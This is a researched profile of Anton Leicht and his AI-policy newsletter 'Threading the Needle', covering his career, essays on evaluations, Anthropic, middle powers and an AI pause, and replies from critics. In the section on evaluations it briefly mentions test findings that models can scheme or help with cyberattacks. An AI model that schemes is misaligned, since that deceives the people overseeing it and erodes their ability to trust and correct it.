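# Anton Leicht's newsletter Threading the Needle: its author, its origins and its place in AI policy debate

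## Who Anton Leicht is and how the newsletter began

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher with a background in German politics, writes the Substack newsletter Threading the Needle. His stated subject is the political economy of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning how money, jobs, voters, companies and governments shape AI policy, and how AI changes them in turn.

A few terms recur in his work. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. AI safety advocates are the people and organisations who press for policy against severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. AI middle powers are countries other than the United States and China that do not build leading models but have money, industry or supply-chain assets that matter to AI. On the front page of *Threading the Needle*, Leicht sorts his posts under politics and AI policy, geopolitics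 and middle powers, and political strategy.

### Philosophy, parliament and lobbying

Leicht trained as a philosopher. He took a BA at Münster with a thesis on decision theory and moral uncertainty, then an M.Sc. in Philosophy and Public Policy at the London School of Economics. In his master's thesis, he proposed a democratic way of handling normative uncertainty, the problem of how to act without knowing which moral view is right.

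Leicht's CV on his website lists two employers from the years that followed, without dates. He was a policy adviser in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, working mostly on economic, geoeconomic and energy questions. He also did political analysis and lobbying in Berlin and Brussels for Berlin Global Advisors, a consultancy for geopolitics and government affairs. According to the public record, he worked for a member of the Bundestag until December 2022. He probably moved to Berlin Global Advisors after that, since the CV starts with his latest post and lists the consultancy above the parliament. He has also advised government in Germany on technology and economic policy, though his published biographies name no ministry.

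He began a doctorate in philosophy at Bayreuth under Johanna Thoma, and its subject changed as he worked on it. The Universität Bayreuth's page *Anton Leicht* describes a project on what normative uncertainty implies for the design of choices that artificial agents make. The later, more political description on the MINT Lab's page *Anton Leicht* covers who should get a say in what AI agents choose, how to combine people's answers into guidance for the agents, and what technical and institutional limits apply. (Leicht was affiliated with the MINT Lab, the philosopher Seth Lazar's research group at the Australian National University.) He was still finishing the dissertation in September 2025 and had submitted it by May 2026. By then its subject was democratic oversight of AI agents.

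### KIRA

Leicht's first job in AI policy proper was at KIRA, a small Berlin think tank whose German name translates as Centre for AI Risks and Impacts. KIRA does research, runs workshops and tries to explain advanced AI to politicians and the public. Daniel Privitera founded it in 2023 and directs it. He is also a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report and was a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to AIDAQ's conference page *Daniel Privitera*.

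KIRA also lobbies, so German law requires it to publish details about itself. In its first entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), it named Leicht as the only employee who lobbied directly. He described his work at KIRA as strategy, research and political outreach in Germany and the EU. The organisation was tiny, declaring between €70,000 and €80,000 in donations for March to December 2023, most of it from the GTR Foundation and a donor named Reinhard Wiesemann, according to the register as of April 2024. Its only declared legislative aim at that point was for the EU's AI Act to impose binding duties on general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, including transparency and evaluation, and to place them on the companies that provide the models, not only on those that use them.

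Its next campaign was about the German state's expertise in AI. In *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI*, an October 2024 op-ed, Privitera and Leicht (2024) complained that other countries were setting up AI security authorities without much bureaucracy, hiring leading technical people and convening expert committees, while Germany did far too little of this. They wanted Germany to pool its expertise with the same determination, partly because it would soon have to implement the AI Act.

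Five months later, Leicht and a KIRA colleague set out the demand in detail. Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, called for a German AI Security Institute on the British model. Its narrow mandate would be to spot new AI trends early, advise the federal government on AI and national security, and do technical research on AI-enabled threats. It would not regulate, because the Federal Network Agency was due to supervise the market under the AI Act, and Fox and Leicht thought a purely advisory body would more easily win AI companies' trust. They proposed a federally owned limited company, which could move quickly and recruit at competitive pay, with a budget on the scale of Britain's, about €60 million a year. Germany had signed a joint statement in 2024 recommending such institutes. It and Italy were the only signatories still outside the institutes'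 international network.

KIRA sent the article to the Chancellery and three ministries on the day it appeared. In June 2026, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) still listed both the request and Leicht, as one of three people who lobby for KIRA. He had another employer by then, so either he had kept some role at KIRA or the organisation had not updated its entry.

### From Berlin to Carnegie

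In 2025 Leicht won a place on the Blog-Build Intensive, a writing fellowship run by the Roots of Progress Institute, which supports authors who write about technological and economic progress. The institute chose 31 fellows from more than 400 applicants for the programme's third cohort and had announced them by 1 September (Roots of Progress Institute, 2025). It introduced Leicht as an AI policy researcher and strategist who writes Threading the Needle.

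That announcement does not mention the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Washington foreign-policy think tank where he now works. By 4 February 2026 his Carnegie staff biography listed him as a visiting scholar in the Technology and International Affairs Program, so he most likely joined in the five months between. Carnegie promoted him to fellow in or about May 2026. It runs the same biography on several regional sites, and the Middle East site had the new title on 25 May, while the Europe site still had the old one on 30 May. The new version no longer calls the newsletter "weekly".

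At Carnegie he researches the geopolitics of AI, the role of middle powers and what the Carnegie Endowment calls the political flashpoints of AI policy, which is to say the same things he writes about on Substack. His work there includes a question-and-answer piece of September 2026 with his colleague Scott Singer, Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

### The blog before the newsletter

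Leicht had frustrations with technology policy and its politics, and he later said on his Roots of Progress Institute fellow page, *Anton Leicht*, that he began writing "when I felt like I had already voiced them to everyone I knew".

Leicht first published on a blog on his personal website, which he started about a year before *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy*, the December 2024 post that best shows his early method. In late 2023, as the EU was finishing the AI Act, he and Dominik Hermle, a frequent co-author, defended rules for the providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build their products. France and Germany feared that such rules would hurt Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the domestic developers they hoped would succeed. Leicht and Hermle replied that European firms lacked the computing power, data and talent to catch up anyway. They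 argued that Europe would have many more companies using AI than building it, and that if a hundred of them used one model, making it safe once would be cheaper than having each company do so separately. KIRA was lobbying for the same position at the time, and Leicht and Hermle made the case for it on grounds of economic self-interest.

The two used the same approach outside AI. In an article during the German budget crisis of the following winter, they proposed a special fund of about €150 billion for economic investment. They spent most of the article explaining why the opposition Christian Democrats, whose votes the fund needed, would gain from helping a government they wanted to defeat.

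In June 2024 Leicht responded to *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. Aschenbrenner predicted rapid progress to human-level AI and then superintelligence, with the US government taking control of the work along the way. Leicht accepted the technical claims for the sake of argument but disputed the politics. He asked why investors would pay for a company's work if success meant that spies would target the company and the state would then take its product. He also doubted the timing. Aschenbrenner expected early human-level systems to be low-risk, so they would hardly alarm Washington, and he expected superintelligence to follow in less than a year, too soon for a slow government to organise a vast project. Leicht added that company leaders who shared Aschenbrenner's forecast would have reason to hide their progress, which would make the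 forecast less likely to come true.

In a third post with Hermle, from the summer or early autumn of 2024, Leicht discussed the AI companies' role in their own governance. The two argued that only profit-driven investors and technology giants can pay for frontier models, so even a company that sincerely cares about safety must maximise profit or fall behind. Their main example was the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which Microsoft proved stronger than the board. They concluded that advocates should expect little from unusual corporate structures, which investors can get round, or from responsible scaling policies, in which companies set out their own safety precautions, because a company can drop them at will. They thought the companies' policy teams do corporate lobbying and deserve the same scepticism as lobbyists in other industries.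 They exempted technical safety staff, because companies also want products that work reliably.

On 1 October 2024 Leicht published a post on the veto of SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety obligations on developers of the most powerful AI models and that AI safety advocates had strongly supported. He expected Governor Gavin Newsom's veto to do damage well beyond California. Politicians elsewhere could now say that if even California found such a law too costly, they could hardly afford one. They could also doubt whether their own rules would ever bind companies based there. Newsom had criticised the bill's use of compute thresholds, under which the law covers a model if enough computing power went into it, and Leicht thought opponents would quote him whenever anyone proposed such thresholds again. He thought the worst effect was polarisation, because advocates had been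 able to present safety policy as common sense that few people opposed, and now they faced an organised opposition. He did not claim that the campaign for the bill had been a mistake from the start.

### The post on evaluations

Developers and outside organisations run evaluations, or "evals", to test what an AI model can do and is likely to do. Leicht's post of 13 December 2024 is a friendly warning to the people who make these tests. He called their technical work impressive and said he was not judging the tests themselves, but he worried about the tests' political future. Evaluations that look for distant or extreme risks have little commercial market, so they depend on governments to pay for them or write them into law. Anything that weakens their standing with politicians therefore threatens this work.

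He began with conflicts of interest. Many evaluation organisations share funders with policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, so the campaigners are in effect seeking business for their sister organisations. The only person he named was Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who was involved in both drafting SB 1047 and Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Leicht wrote that the conflict was eventually resolved but had arguably reduced political support in the meantime. He wanted evaluators to become ordinary service companies, with government institutes and independent groups deciding which tests to order.

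He then argued that a finding that a model *can* do something frightening makes headlines almost as easily if the model does it in 1 per cent of trials as in 50. Careful work on how often a model misbehaves goes mostly unnoticed. Developers also benefit from frightening results, because a model that can scheme or help with a cyberattack is evidently capable. Evaluators therefore risk looking like part of the companies' publicity.

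The results can also be read in opposite ways, which Leicht called the "rabbit-duck problem" after the drawing that can look like either animal. If testers report that a model did something dangerous under certain conditions, people who were already worried will point to the dangerous act, while others will point out that the testers prompted the model to misbehave. Leicht found both readings too simple. But he argued that as long as both are available, legislators cannot agree on a threshold, because one side will hold that a model has crossed it and the other will dismiss the same result as a toy example. He asked for more tests of what models tend to do unprompted, and for estimates of how much real harm a model's help would add.

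His last worry was that people would get used to alarming findings. At the time, he wrote, no jurisdiction required a model to achieve particular evaluation results before release. Companies published alarming findings and released the models anyway. Leicht argued that if the findings show serious present danger, evaluators should loudly demand that companies stop. If the findings only indicate where the technology is heading, as he believed, presenting them dramatically is crying wolf. Either way, evaluators lose credibility, and an opponent of regulation can later say that they had worried about o1, then a recent OpenAI model, and nothing happened. He proposed that each evaluation end in a recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, and state whether it concerned the current model or future ones. He also suggested that using evaluations more widely under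 the existing conditions might make matters worse.

The argument is almost entirely about incentives. Apart from the Hendrycks case, Leicht offered little evidence that politicians had begun to discount evaluations, and the o1 debate was one he imagined. His remedies also conflict. He wanted evaluators out of politics, but recommending that a release be blocked is a highly political act for a technical body. He saw this problem and suggested that a neutral body might draw the conclusions instead of the evaluators.

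### The move to Substack

Leicht carried several of these posts over to Substack, where the evaluations piece became "The AI Eval Political Economy". In *Dispatches*, his section for shorter pieces, the posts on *Situational Awareness* and SB 1047 and a 9 January 2025 post on inference scaling (giving a model more computing power while it answers) are all marked as archived and not optimised for Substack. The next post, "A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers" of 23 January 2025, has no such note. The first new long essay listed under *Essays*, "The AI Takeoff Political Economy", followed on 30 January.

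Threading the Needle therefore probably began as a newsletter in January 2025, though this date is inferred from the labels, not announced by Leicht. The likes on its posts fit that date. An early listing shows likes on every post from 23 January onwards and none on older posts, including the evaluations post, which lacks the archive note. By the end of March, Leicht had written about labour politics, national security and the prospects of international AI governance. He had also told AI safety advocates, in the title of a February essay, that their policy work "Can't Go On Like This".

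## What the newsletter publishes, how often and for whom

### How often it appears

Threading the Needle came out about once a week in its first months. In April 2025 Leicht sorted his posts into a list of essays and a list of shorter dispatches. Together the lists contain 11 posts from 23 January to 7 April, an average of one every 7.4 days, with no gap longer than 11 days.

A year later Leicht was publishing half as often. The 12 most recent posts in his archive as of June 2026 run from 17 December 2025 to 4 June 2026, an average of one every 15.4 days. The pace was also less even. He posted four times between 6 February and 3 March, around the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, and then not again for four weeks.

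It is harder to say when he slowed down. The surviving copies of his section lists include 15 posts for the months in between and probably miss some, since none covers geopolitics from mid-June to late October 2025. Reletter, a commercial newsletter directory, counted 55 issues by mid-March 2026, 18 more than the lists include up to that date. If Reletter is right, most of the missing posts belong to the second half of 2025, and Leicht kept close to a weekly pace until about the new year. The posts of 19 November, 26 November, 5 December and 17 December are consistent with that pace. But Reletter does not explain what it counts as an issue, so this is a guess.

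Until about May 2026, Leicht's Carnegie Endowment biography called Threading the Needle "a weekly Substack publication", though by then it was closer to fortnightly. His job there may partly explain the slower pace, because it gave him other places to publish.

The latest posts in the June 2026 archive are "Cut Off" (13 May), on how access to frontier AI will soon be "scarce and selective", and "Betting on Humans" (4 June), written with Dean W. Ball. The count ends there, so it does not cover the second half of the year. Leicht was still writing in September, when Carnegie's blog, Emissary, published his piece with Singer on slowing AI development (15 September).

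### Sections and subjects

In April 2025 the newsletter had three sections, Essays, Dispatches and Bylines, named for the type of text rather than its subject. By that summer Leicht had replaced them with AI & Politics, AI & Geopolitics and AI & Political Strategy. By October these had become Politics & AI Policy, Geopolitics & Middle Powers, and Political Strategy. The sections overlap a good deal. Leicht filed his March 2025 essay "The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy" under all three. It discusses what happens if human-level AI disrupts political institutions before they can prepare for further progress.

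His topics changed more than the labels suggest. In February and March 2025 he wrote mostly about the strategy of AI safety advocates and the prospects for governing AI internationally. From June to August he published three essays on AI and jobs. He argued that political support was growing for a policy platform nobody had written yet. He also expected automation to look normal at first and existential only later, which makes it hard to time a response. In the last essay he sketched four directions the argument over jobs could take, including populism.

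That autumn he turned to the American right, the AI companies and preemption, the attempt to override state AI laws with federal policy. Six of the seven posts from 17 December 2025 to 3 March 2026 deal with America's allies, middle powers or AI summits, whereas only one of the first eleven posts of 2025 was mainly about middle powers. From the end of March he returned to domestic politics, with essays on a pause, accelerationism (the view that AI development should go faster) and salience (how much voters and politicians notice and care about an issue).

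### Advice to Anthropic

A good example from Politics & AI Policy is *Anthropic Against Itself* (Leicht, 2025), an essay of 5 December 2025 about a single company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had come under attack for three things in quick succession. It had supported SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from frontier developers. Its co-founder Jack Clark had described a strategy of making frontier systems transparent and then using the findings to ask for further policy. It had also published details of a cyber-espionage campaign that attackers ran through its coding tool, Claude Code.

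Leicht thought the critics exaggerated. Anyone who believes a technology is dangerous will expect more information to help the case for regulating it, so Clark's strategy didn't require fearmongering. He thought the main problem was that Anthropic had taken on too many roles. Besides building frontier models, it wanted to be a neutral authority on what AI does, advocate for particular laws, and keep more distance from the Trump administration than its competitors did.

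Leicht cared most about the neutral authority because of what safety advocates call warning shots, smaller harms or near misses that reveal a larger danger and prompt politicians to act. Somebody has to recognise a near miss and trace it to AI, which is difficult with a cyber or biological attack, and a frontier developer has usage data that outsiders lack. But if the developer also advocates regulation, opponents discount its alarming findings. The developer then has a reason to publish something more alarming to compensate, and its opponents trust it even less. Leicht stressed that this can happen even if the company never exaggerates.

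So he advised Anthropic to do less politics and protect its credibility as a source. He doubted that its policy voice would matter much in future anyway, since he expected AI laws to pass as victories of one side over the other, with little need for a thoughtful company in the middle. He admitted that nobody would believe the change at first and that the benefits would take years to appear. That is a serious drawback for a company that expects AI to transform the world within a few years, and he acknowledged that Anthropic might prefer to give up neutrality instead.

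The essay is in tension with his post on evaluations from a year earlier, which argued that developers benefit from frightening results. In the essay he wrote that developers have "some incentive against crying wolf", and he did not reconcile the two claims. He also suggested that Anthropic's leaders might copy Greg Brockman of OpenAI and fund political committees with some plausible deniability, which would hardly help a company that wants to be seen as neutral. His warning about friction with the administration held up better. In December he wrote that Anthropic had not yet lost government contracts over its distance from the administration. By 3 March he was writing about "an escalating conflict between the Pentagon and AI developer Anthropic", according to Reletter's excerpt from that post.

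### Advice to middle powers

In *Import Imperatives*, the essay that best represents Geopolitics & Middle Powers, Leicht (2026) told the governments of middle powers to buy frontier AI from abroad and stop trying to build it.

He first argued that a slightly worse model would not be good enough. He expected AI to make competition so tight that small differences in capability would decide who wins, as microseconds already do in high-frequency trading. Firms with weaker systems would lose business to foreign rivals. Public authorities would be overwhelmed by AI-written filings, legal challenges and automated messages. Attackers would have stolen or near-frontier models, and a country with worse ones would struggle to defend itself. He called all of this uncertain but likely enough that a responsible government should plan for it.

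He thought no country besides the United States and China could build such models at home, because no other country has enough capital, energy, chips and talent. The most ambitious projects elsewhere promised to match the computing capacity America had a year earlier, and the frontier would have moved again by the time they were finished. He was most critical of governments that understand how important AI is and then put a few hundred million into a national champion. In his view, such a project fails slowly, and whenever a shock makes the government think it should act, it can tell itself that the project is already its response. The government may also push businesses and civil servants into using worse domestic products. His example was French officials who spend the start of every meeting struggling with a domestic version of Zoom and then phone each other.

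Nor did he want countries to rely on open models, which he put about a generation behind the frontier, or on ordinary subscriptions, whose terms young companies can change at will. He proposed "compute for access", a framework agreement in which a government supports the building of data centres and the developer guarantees AI services to the state and to the country's firms. He matched the terms to what could go wrong:

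- A supplier may raise its prices or withhold its best version. Countries can guard against this by keeping the ability to switch models, both in their data centres and in the software built around the models.
- A supplier may ration computing power in a shortage, or to push up prices, as oil exporters do. Nobody can stockpile AI capability, so he recommended spreading contracts over several countries and companies and building some capacity at home.
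- A supplier may cut a country off altogether. He saw no complete protection against this, only secure domestic systems for national security and a weaker allied developer, such as France's Mistral, as a joint fallback.

Leicht has since changed his mind about whether middle powers should build frontier models. According to Tom Reed's summary of a July 2026 interview, he wants them to develop their own together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies. This differs from the small national projects he had criticised, but in February he had called it exceedingly unlikely that middle powers would develop frontier systems at all. His new position reflects the third danger on his February list, that a country dependent on a dominant power for AI has little to bargain with if that power wants its land or a military base. "Cut Off", published in May, suggests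 that he had come to think restricted access was likely.

### Advice to advocates

Political Strategy is where Leicht most often writes for AI safety advocates. In "How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong", from January 2026, he argued for "pivoting from global governance to national interests", meaning that advocates in middle powers should spend less effort on worldwide rules and more on helping their own governments get through the arrival of AI. A Canadian reader then posted *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many safety advocates use, to ask people from middle powers what they thought of the essay.

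The section also includes criticism of others. In "The Real Sycophancy Problem", from May 2025, Leicht warned that transparent political opportunism could hurt frontier AI policy on both sides of the aisle. In "Powerless Predictions", a month earlier, he complained that sophisticated forecasts of AI progress didn't affect anyone's policy strategy.

### The usual form

Most of the posts are long essays with one argument, which is often clear from the subtitle. *Anthropic Against Itself* runs to more than 2,000 words and *Import Imperatives* to well over 3,000. Leicht usually begins by granting that the people he criticises mean well or have understood half of the problem. He then explains why their plan will fail politically and what they should do instead, and closes with a short outlook. He often addresses them directly, as in the heading "You Don't Have The Cards", aimed at middle powers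 in *Import Imperatives*.

Leicht describes his subject on his Roots of Progress Institute fellow page as "the tricky politics that arise when fast progress meets slow institutions", which helps explain why he advises nearly everyone. He gives the most advice to safety advocates, in posts such as "Don't Build An AI Safety Movement" and "Press Play To Continue". In November 2025 he also told AI developers that overstating how indispensable they are would damage pro-AI policy in general, and in April 2026 he looked for a better kind of accelerationism. A smaller group of posts, such as "The Next Three Phases of AI Politics", looks ahead to coming political fights without advising any one camp.

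Leicht relies far more on reasoning about incentives than on data. Some of his evidence comes from private conversations, such as what middle-power officials ask him or how people in Washington talk about Anthropic. Readers cannot check these remarks, but as a former lobbyist he can report things that most bloggers cannot.

### Who reads it

The newsletter appears to be free. Reletter lists only free issues, and both essays described at length above are open to anyone. No subscriber figure is public.

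The newsletter's posts get a modest number of visible likes. In Leicht's lists from 2025, eighteen posts from January to August of that year have between 5 and 31 likes, with a median of 16. The June essay "AI & Jobs: Politics without Policy" had the most. His notes on Dean Ball's proposal for private AI governance had the fewest, but they were at most about a month old when counted. Older posts gained few additional likes. "The Early Death of International AI Governance", for example, went from 24 in April to 26 in a list from that summer.

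Comments are even rarer, and the lists show how many there are but not who wrote them. The 11 posts of early 2025 had drawn 21 comments by that April, a third of them on "AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This". The 12 posts up to June 2026 had drawn three, one each on "Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?", "Press Play To Continue" and "Cut Off". People probably hadn't lost interest, because in the same period Carnegie promoted Leicht and other writers sought him out. Readers may have replied elsewhere, as the Canadian reader did.

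Likes are a poor guide to a policy newsletter's audience. Subscribers can read the whole text by email and leave no public trace. Likes appear under the reader's name, and an official or a minister's adviser has little to gain from endorsing an essay that attacks a company or a campaign group. A subscriber figure would not reliably show who reads the newsletter either, because it counts a student and a senior official equally, includes people who never open the email, and misses anyone who gets the text from a colleague.

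Like counts can mislead. "The AI Takeoff Political Economy" had 15 likes in April 2025 and still had 15 in August. Yet Pethokoukis (2025) used it as the starting point for an interview, *The political economy of AI*, which he published on 9 April for paying subscribers to his newsletter, Faster, Please! By August 2026, the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk had introduced Leicht to its audience as the writer of an "excellent Substack" in *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*. Both are evidence that people who write about policy for a living read him, but neither they nor the low number of likes show that officials do.

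## The dispute over a popular safety movement and an AI pause

Leicht's most detailed published critics are campaigners whom he advised to change course. They responded in particular to two of his essays. In the first, from September 2025, he argued against building a popular movement for AI safety. In the second, from March 2026, he argued against a pause, meaning a government-imposed halt to developing more capable AI.

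### The case against a movement

Leicht published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* on 3 September 2025. At the time, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction risk from AI, were about to publish a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The protest group PauseAI had recently made national headlines in Britain with a campaign against Google DeepMind. Many advocates thought quiet work with officials had stopped producing results and wanted voters to put pressure on politicians. Leicht had criticised the field's policy work since February, but he expected mobilising voters to do more harm than good.

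Leicht first argued that popular movements have trouble changing their demands. Supporters commit to a broad idea and a few specific demands, and they judge progress by the demands, so a change can feel like betrayal. But useful AI safety policy has to keep changing because the technology does. By 2025, a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, would have been asking for something unworkable. The policies that advocates did agree on, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, were too modest to attract mass support. Leicht compared such a movement to the campaign to take Britain out of the EU, which united people with very different motives behind one policy and, in his view, could not have moved them on to another.

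Supporters of AI safety also cannot see when they are winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and still know what their goal is. Leicht wrote that some apparent victories for AI safety might even do harm, for instance if developers stopped releasing their most advanced models and used them only internally.

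He thought other causes would easily take over a movement with no steady demand and no measure of success. To grow, it would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment, inequality or big technology companies, and far more voters share those worries. A politician could then satisfy the movement with AI regulation that did little about catastrophic risk.

The field would also be risking the public support it already had. A few months earlier, 99 senators had voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht gave much of the credit to popular opposition, which Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had voiced and senators believed was genuine. If safety groups had spent the previous year organising that opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it as astroturfing, an organised campaign made to look like spontaneous public feeling.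 Leicht argued that politicians care little about the votes of 5,000 activists but treat the activists as a sign of what many other people think, and that this sign is much weaker if somebody recruited and placed them.

His last argument was about how protest would affect the field's policy experts. Researchers who study protest describe a radical flank effect, in which a movement's most radical wing helps or hurts its moderates. The moderates can gain by looking reasonable in comparison, but only if the public sees them as clearly separate from the radicals. Leicht doubted that it would. Most people know little about the field, so a noisy protest would shape their whole idea of it, and opponents could point out that the protesters and the policy experts shared funders.

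He instead proposed narrow groups that speak for one constituency or on one issue. He praised Encode, a youth advocacy organisation that had made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material, and suggested similar groups for workers or for artists concerned about copyright. He told funders to distance themselves clearly from movement-building.

The argument about astroturfing rests mostly on one Senate vote and on a guess about how it would have gone otherwise. It also applies to Leicht's alternative of narrow groups, which he liked partly because the public would not identify them as primarily safety organisations. If AI safety funders paid for a group that claimed to speak for artists, an opponent who traced the money could call that astroturfing too, with better reason than for an open safety campaign.

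### Sherman's objection and other replies

John Sherman, who runs the YouTube channel The AI Risk Network, replied angrily in the comments. He had worked in television and video and had come to the subject from outside the field. He read the essay as a claim that a small group in San Francisco should decide who may know and talk about a danger to his children, and he called that morally wrong. He also thought it was bad strategy, writing that no mass movement has succeeded without the masses and that politicians will do nothing until ordinary people, moved by simple messages, demand action. In his view, protecting the experts' reputation would achieve little because people believe their neighbours more than they believe experts.

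Leicht answered that he had never said people should stay out of it. He called democratic engagement with AI clearly important and said he opposed only strategic efforts to build and incubate it. He added that such efforts could hurt Sherman's own work, because suspicion of astroturfing would spread to people who had organised themselves. He also argued that if the public was as ready to act as Sherman believed, nobody needed to build a movement.

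This answers the moral charge, but the line Leicht drew is hard to apply, because Sherman was an outsider whom an expert organisation then hired. According to Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the Center for AI Safety made him its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want AI shut down once they learned of the risk. The episode is a small example of the damage by association that Leicht had predicted.

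Another commenter agreed with much of the essay but thought Leicht had misread Brexit. The commenter argued that the coalition behind Brexit had reassembled less than a decade later, under the same leader and for similar reasons, and now complained that elites had thwarted Brexit. A movement to pause AI could likewise keep expanding its demands and blame each failure on AI elites. The commenter thought this strengthened Leicht's conclusion, since expanding demands rarely lead to good policy. If the commenter is right, a safety movement might last much longer than Leicht expected, and its founders would have even less control over it.

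Transformer interviewed Leicht as a prominent opponent of a popular movement. He acknowledged a "huge epistemic gap" between AI insiders and everyone else and said he had no solution to it. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First called Leicht's perspective typical of the "anti-politics" of AI safety. McCoy argued that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the law. The article cites a 2025 Seismic poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, and concludes that the cause may need to join a coalition of others to be heard at all. The same poll supports Leicht's fear about such a coalition, because the lowest-ranked concern is the easiest to drop in a negotiation.

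### The moratorium bill

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would halt construction of AI data centres across the United States. The halt would last until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe and effective, that workers shared in the gains, and that data centres did not raise electricity prices or harm communities and the environment (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable safeguards. Sanders's office presented it as a "reasonable pause" in AI development.

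Leicht replied six days later with an essay, *Press Play To Continue*. He addressed it to readers who care mainly or only about catastrophic risk, and argued that they too should oppose a pause.

Leicht first argued that AI development was going unusually well. Each technical advance had come as soon as the available chips allowed, so there was little "compute overhang" (spare computing power that a new technique could suddenly exploit). Progress was therefore slow enough for people to learn from mistakes. Several private companies, rather than a government or a monopolist, led the field, and they had to compete for staff and customers. Liberal democracies controlled most of the supply chain, which gave their legislatures power over the technology. Leicht thought these conditions were partly luck, and that if a pause broke up the industry, its replacement might lack all of them.

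In Congress, support for a pause came from the populist left and right, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy for the concerns behind the bill. Leicht noted that earlier ideas with the same backing, such as a cap on credit card interest, had mostly failed because moderates distrust anything both fringes like. He expected many moderates to condemn the moratorium, since that would be an easy way to show that their own AI proposals were not against growth.

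Leicht thought a pause might still pass in the upheaval after an AI shock, but that it would be a bad one. Safety advocates would be among the weakest members of the coalition behind it, so the coalition would drop their requirements first. Politicians would want a result before the presidential primaries and leave the hard parts for later.

The hardest part of an AI pause is securing an international treaty. Leicht argued that if only the United States paused, chips, money and talent would eventually move elsewhere, probably beyond the reach of democratic legislatures. Advocates of a pause know this and want an international agreement, but he thought Washington had neither the goodwill among its allies nor the leverage over China to get one quickly. A single country that stayed out could become the new home of AI development, and a domestic moratorium could pass years before a treaty. Although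 partial success is still worth having in most areas of policy, he thought a partial pause would be worse than no pause.

Some advocates defend extreme proposals by arguing that they make milder ones acceptable, which is known as the radical flank effect. Leicht replied that the effect requires moderates who want a milder version of the same thing, and that he could find none. The Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected the whole premise within hours, with comments such as "idiocy" and "China First".

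His own plan had three steps:

1. States, the federal government and international bodies introduce overlapping rules on transparency, safety reporting and whistleblowers, and governments hire people who can use the information.
2. Governments help create a closely supervised market in which independent assessors check whether developers keep their promises.
3. Legislators use what the assessors find to write narrow laws against specific safety failures that the market does not correct.

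He thought this could happen "within months to years".

### Krueger's reply

"Contra Leicht on AI Pauses" appeared on the discussion site LessWrong on 14 April. Copies of the post circulate without a byline, but the site's podcast listing, LessWrong (2026), lists David Scott Krueger as its author. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* that Krueger, a computer scientist and former Cambridge professor, helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute and thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. He works full-time for Evitable, which campaigns to stop the development of advanced AI.

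Krueger went through the essay section by section and called it "not very well argued". He first objected that Leicht treated a pause as a fresh draw from a fixed set of possible futures, which makes sense only if nobody uses the time for its purpose, improving the situation before development resumes. He also disputed that the situation was good, arguing that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend, and that competition between companies drives a race. In his view, it hardly matters which country wins a race that probably ends in extinction. He expected the speed-up from AI systems that do AI research to dwarf any effect of spare computing power.

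He accused Leicht of assuming a stable political climate in the middle of rapid change. He cited research by the polling firm Blue Rose, which had found that AI was growing in salience faster than any other issue. If Congress passed a unilateral pause, he expected the national security establishment to resist it and the president to either veto it or seek an international one. He also pointed out that some safety advocates would welcome the delay from a data centre moratorium even without the rest of their programme.

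Krueger was most dismissive of the three steps. Transparency and audits are meant partly to find out whether a system is too dangerous to build, and he asked what Leicht would do if it was. Anyone who then concluded that only a global pause would help would have lost years they could have spent preparing one.

Leicht replied in the comments and partly conceded the first objection. He called it "fair" and said his essay had not properly developed the idea that a pause changes the odds. He then argued that AI companies depend on investors who expect constant expansion, so a pause would probably ruin many of them. Other people would still know that advanced AI was possible and would look for ways to build it, perhaps ways designed to avoid a pause movement's notice. Development could then resume with less dependence on large, visible data centres and without America's head start.

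He rejected the idea that security officials would rescue the policy, because they would have to be strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years while diplomats negotiated, but too weak or uninterested to block it entirely. He also doubted that a president would veto a measure popular enough to win 60 senators. The two disagreed less about the movement itself than the titles of their posts suggest. Leicht agreed that an anti-AI movement would arise whatever he wrote. He wanted people who worry about extinction to keep their cause separate from it, because he thought they could more easily damage their own position than influence everyone else's.

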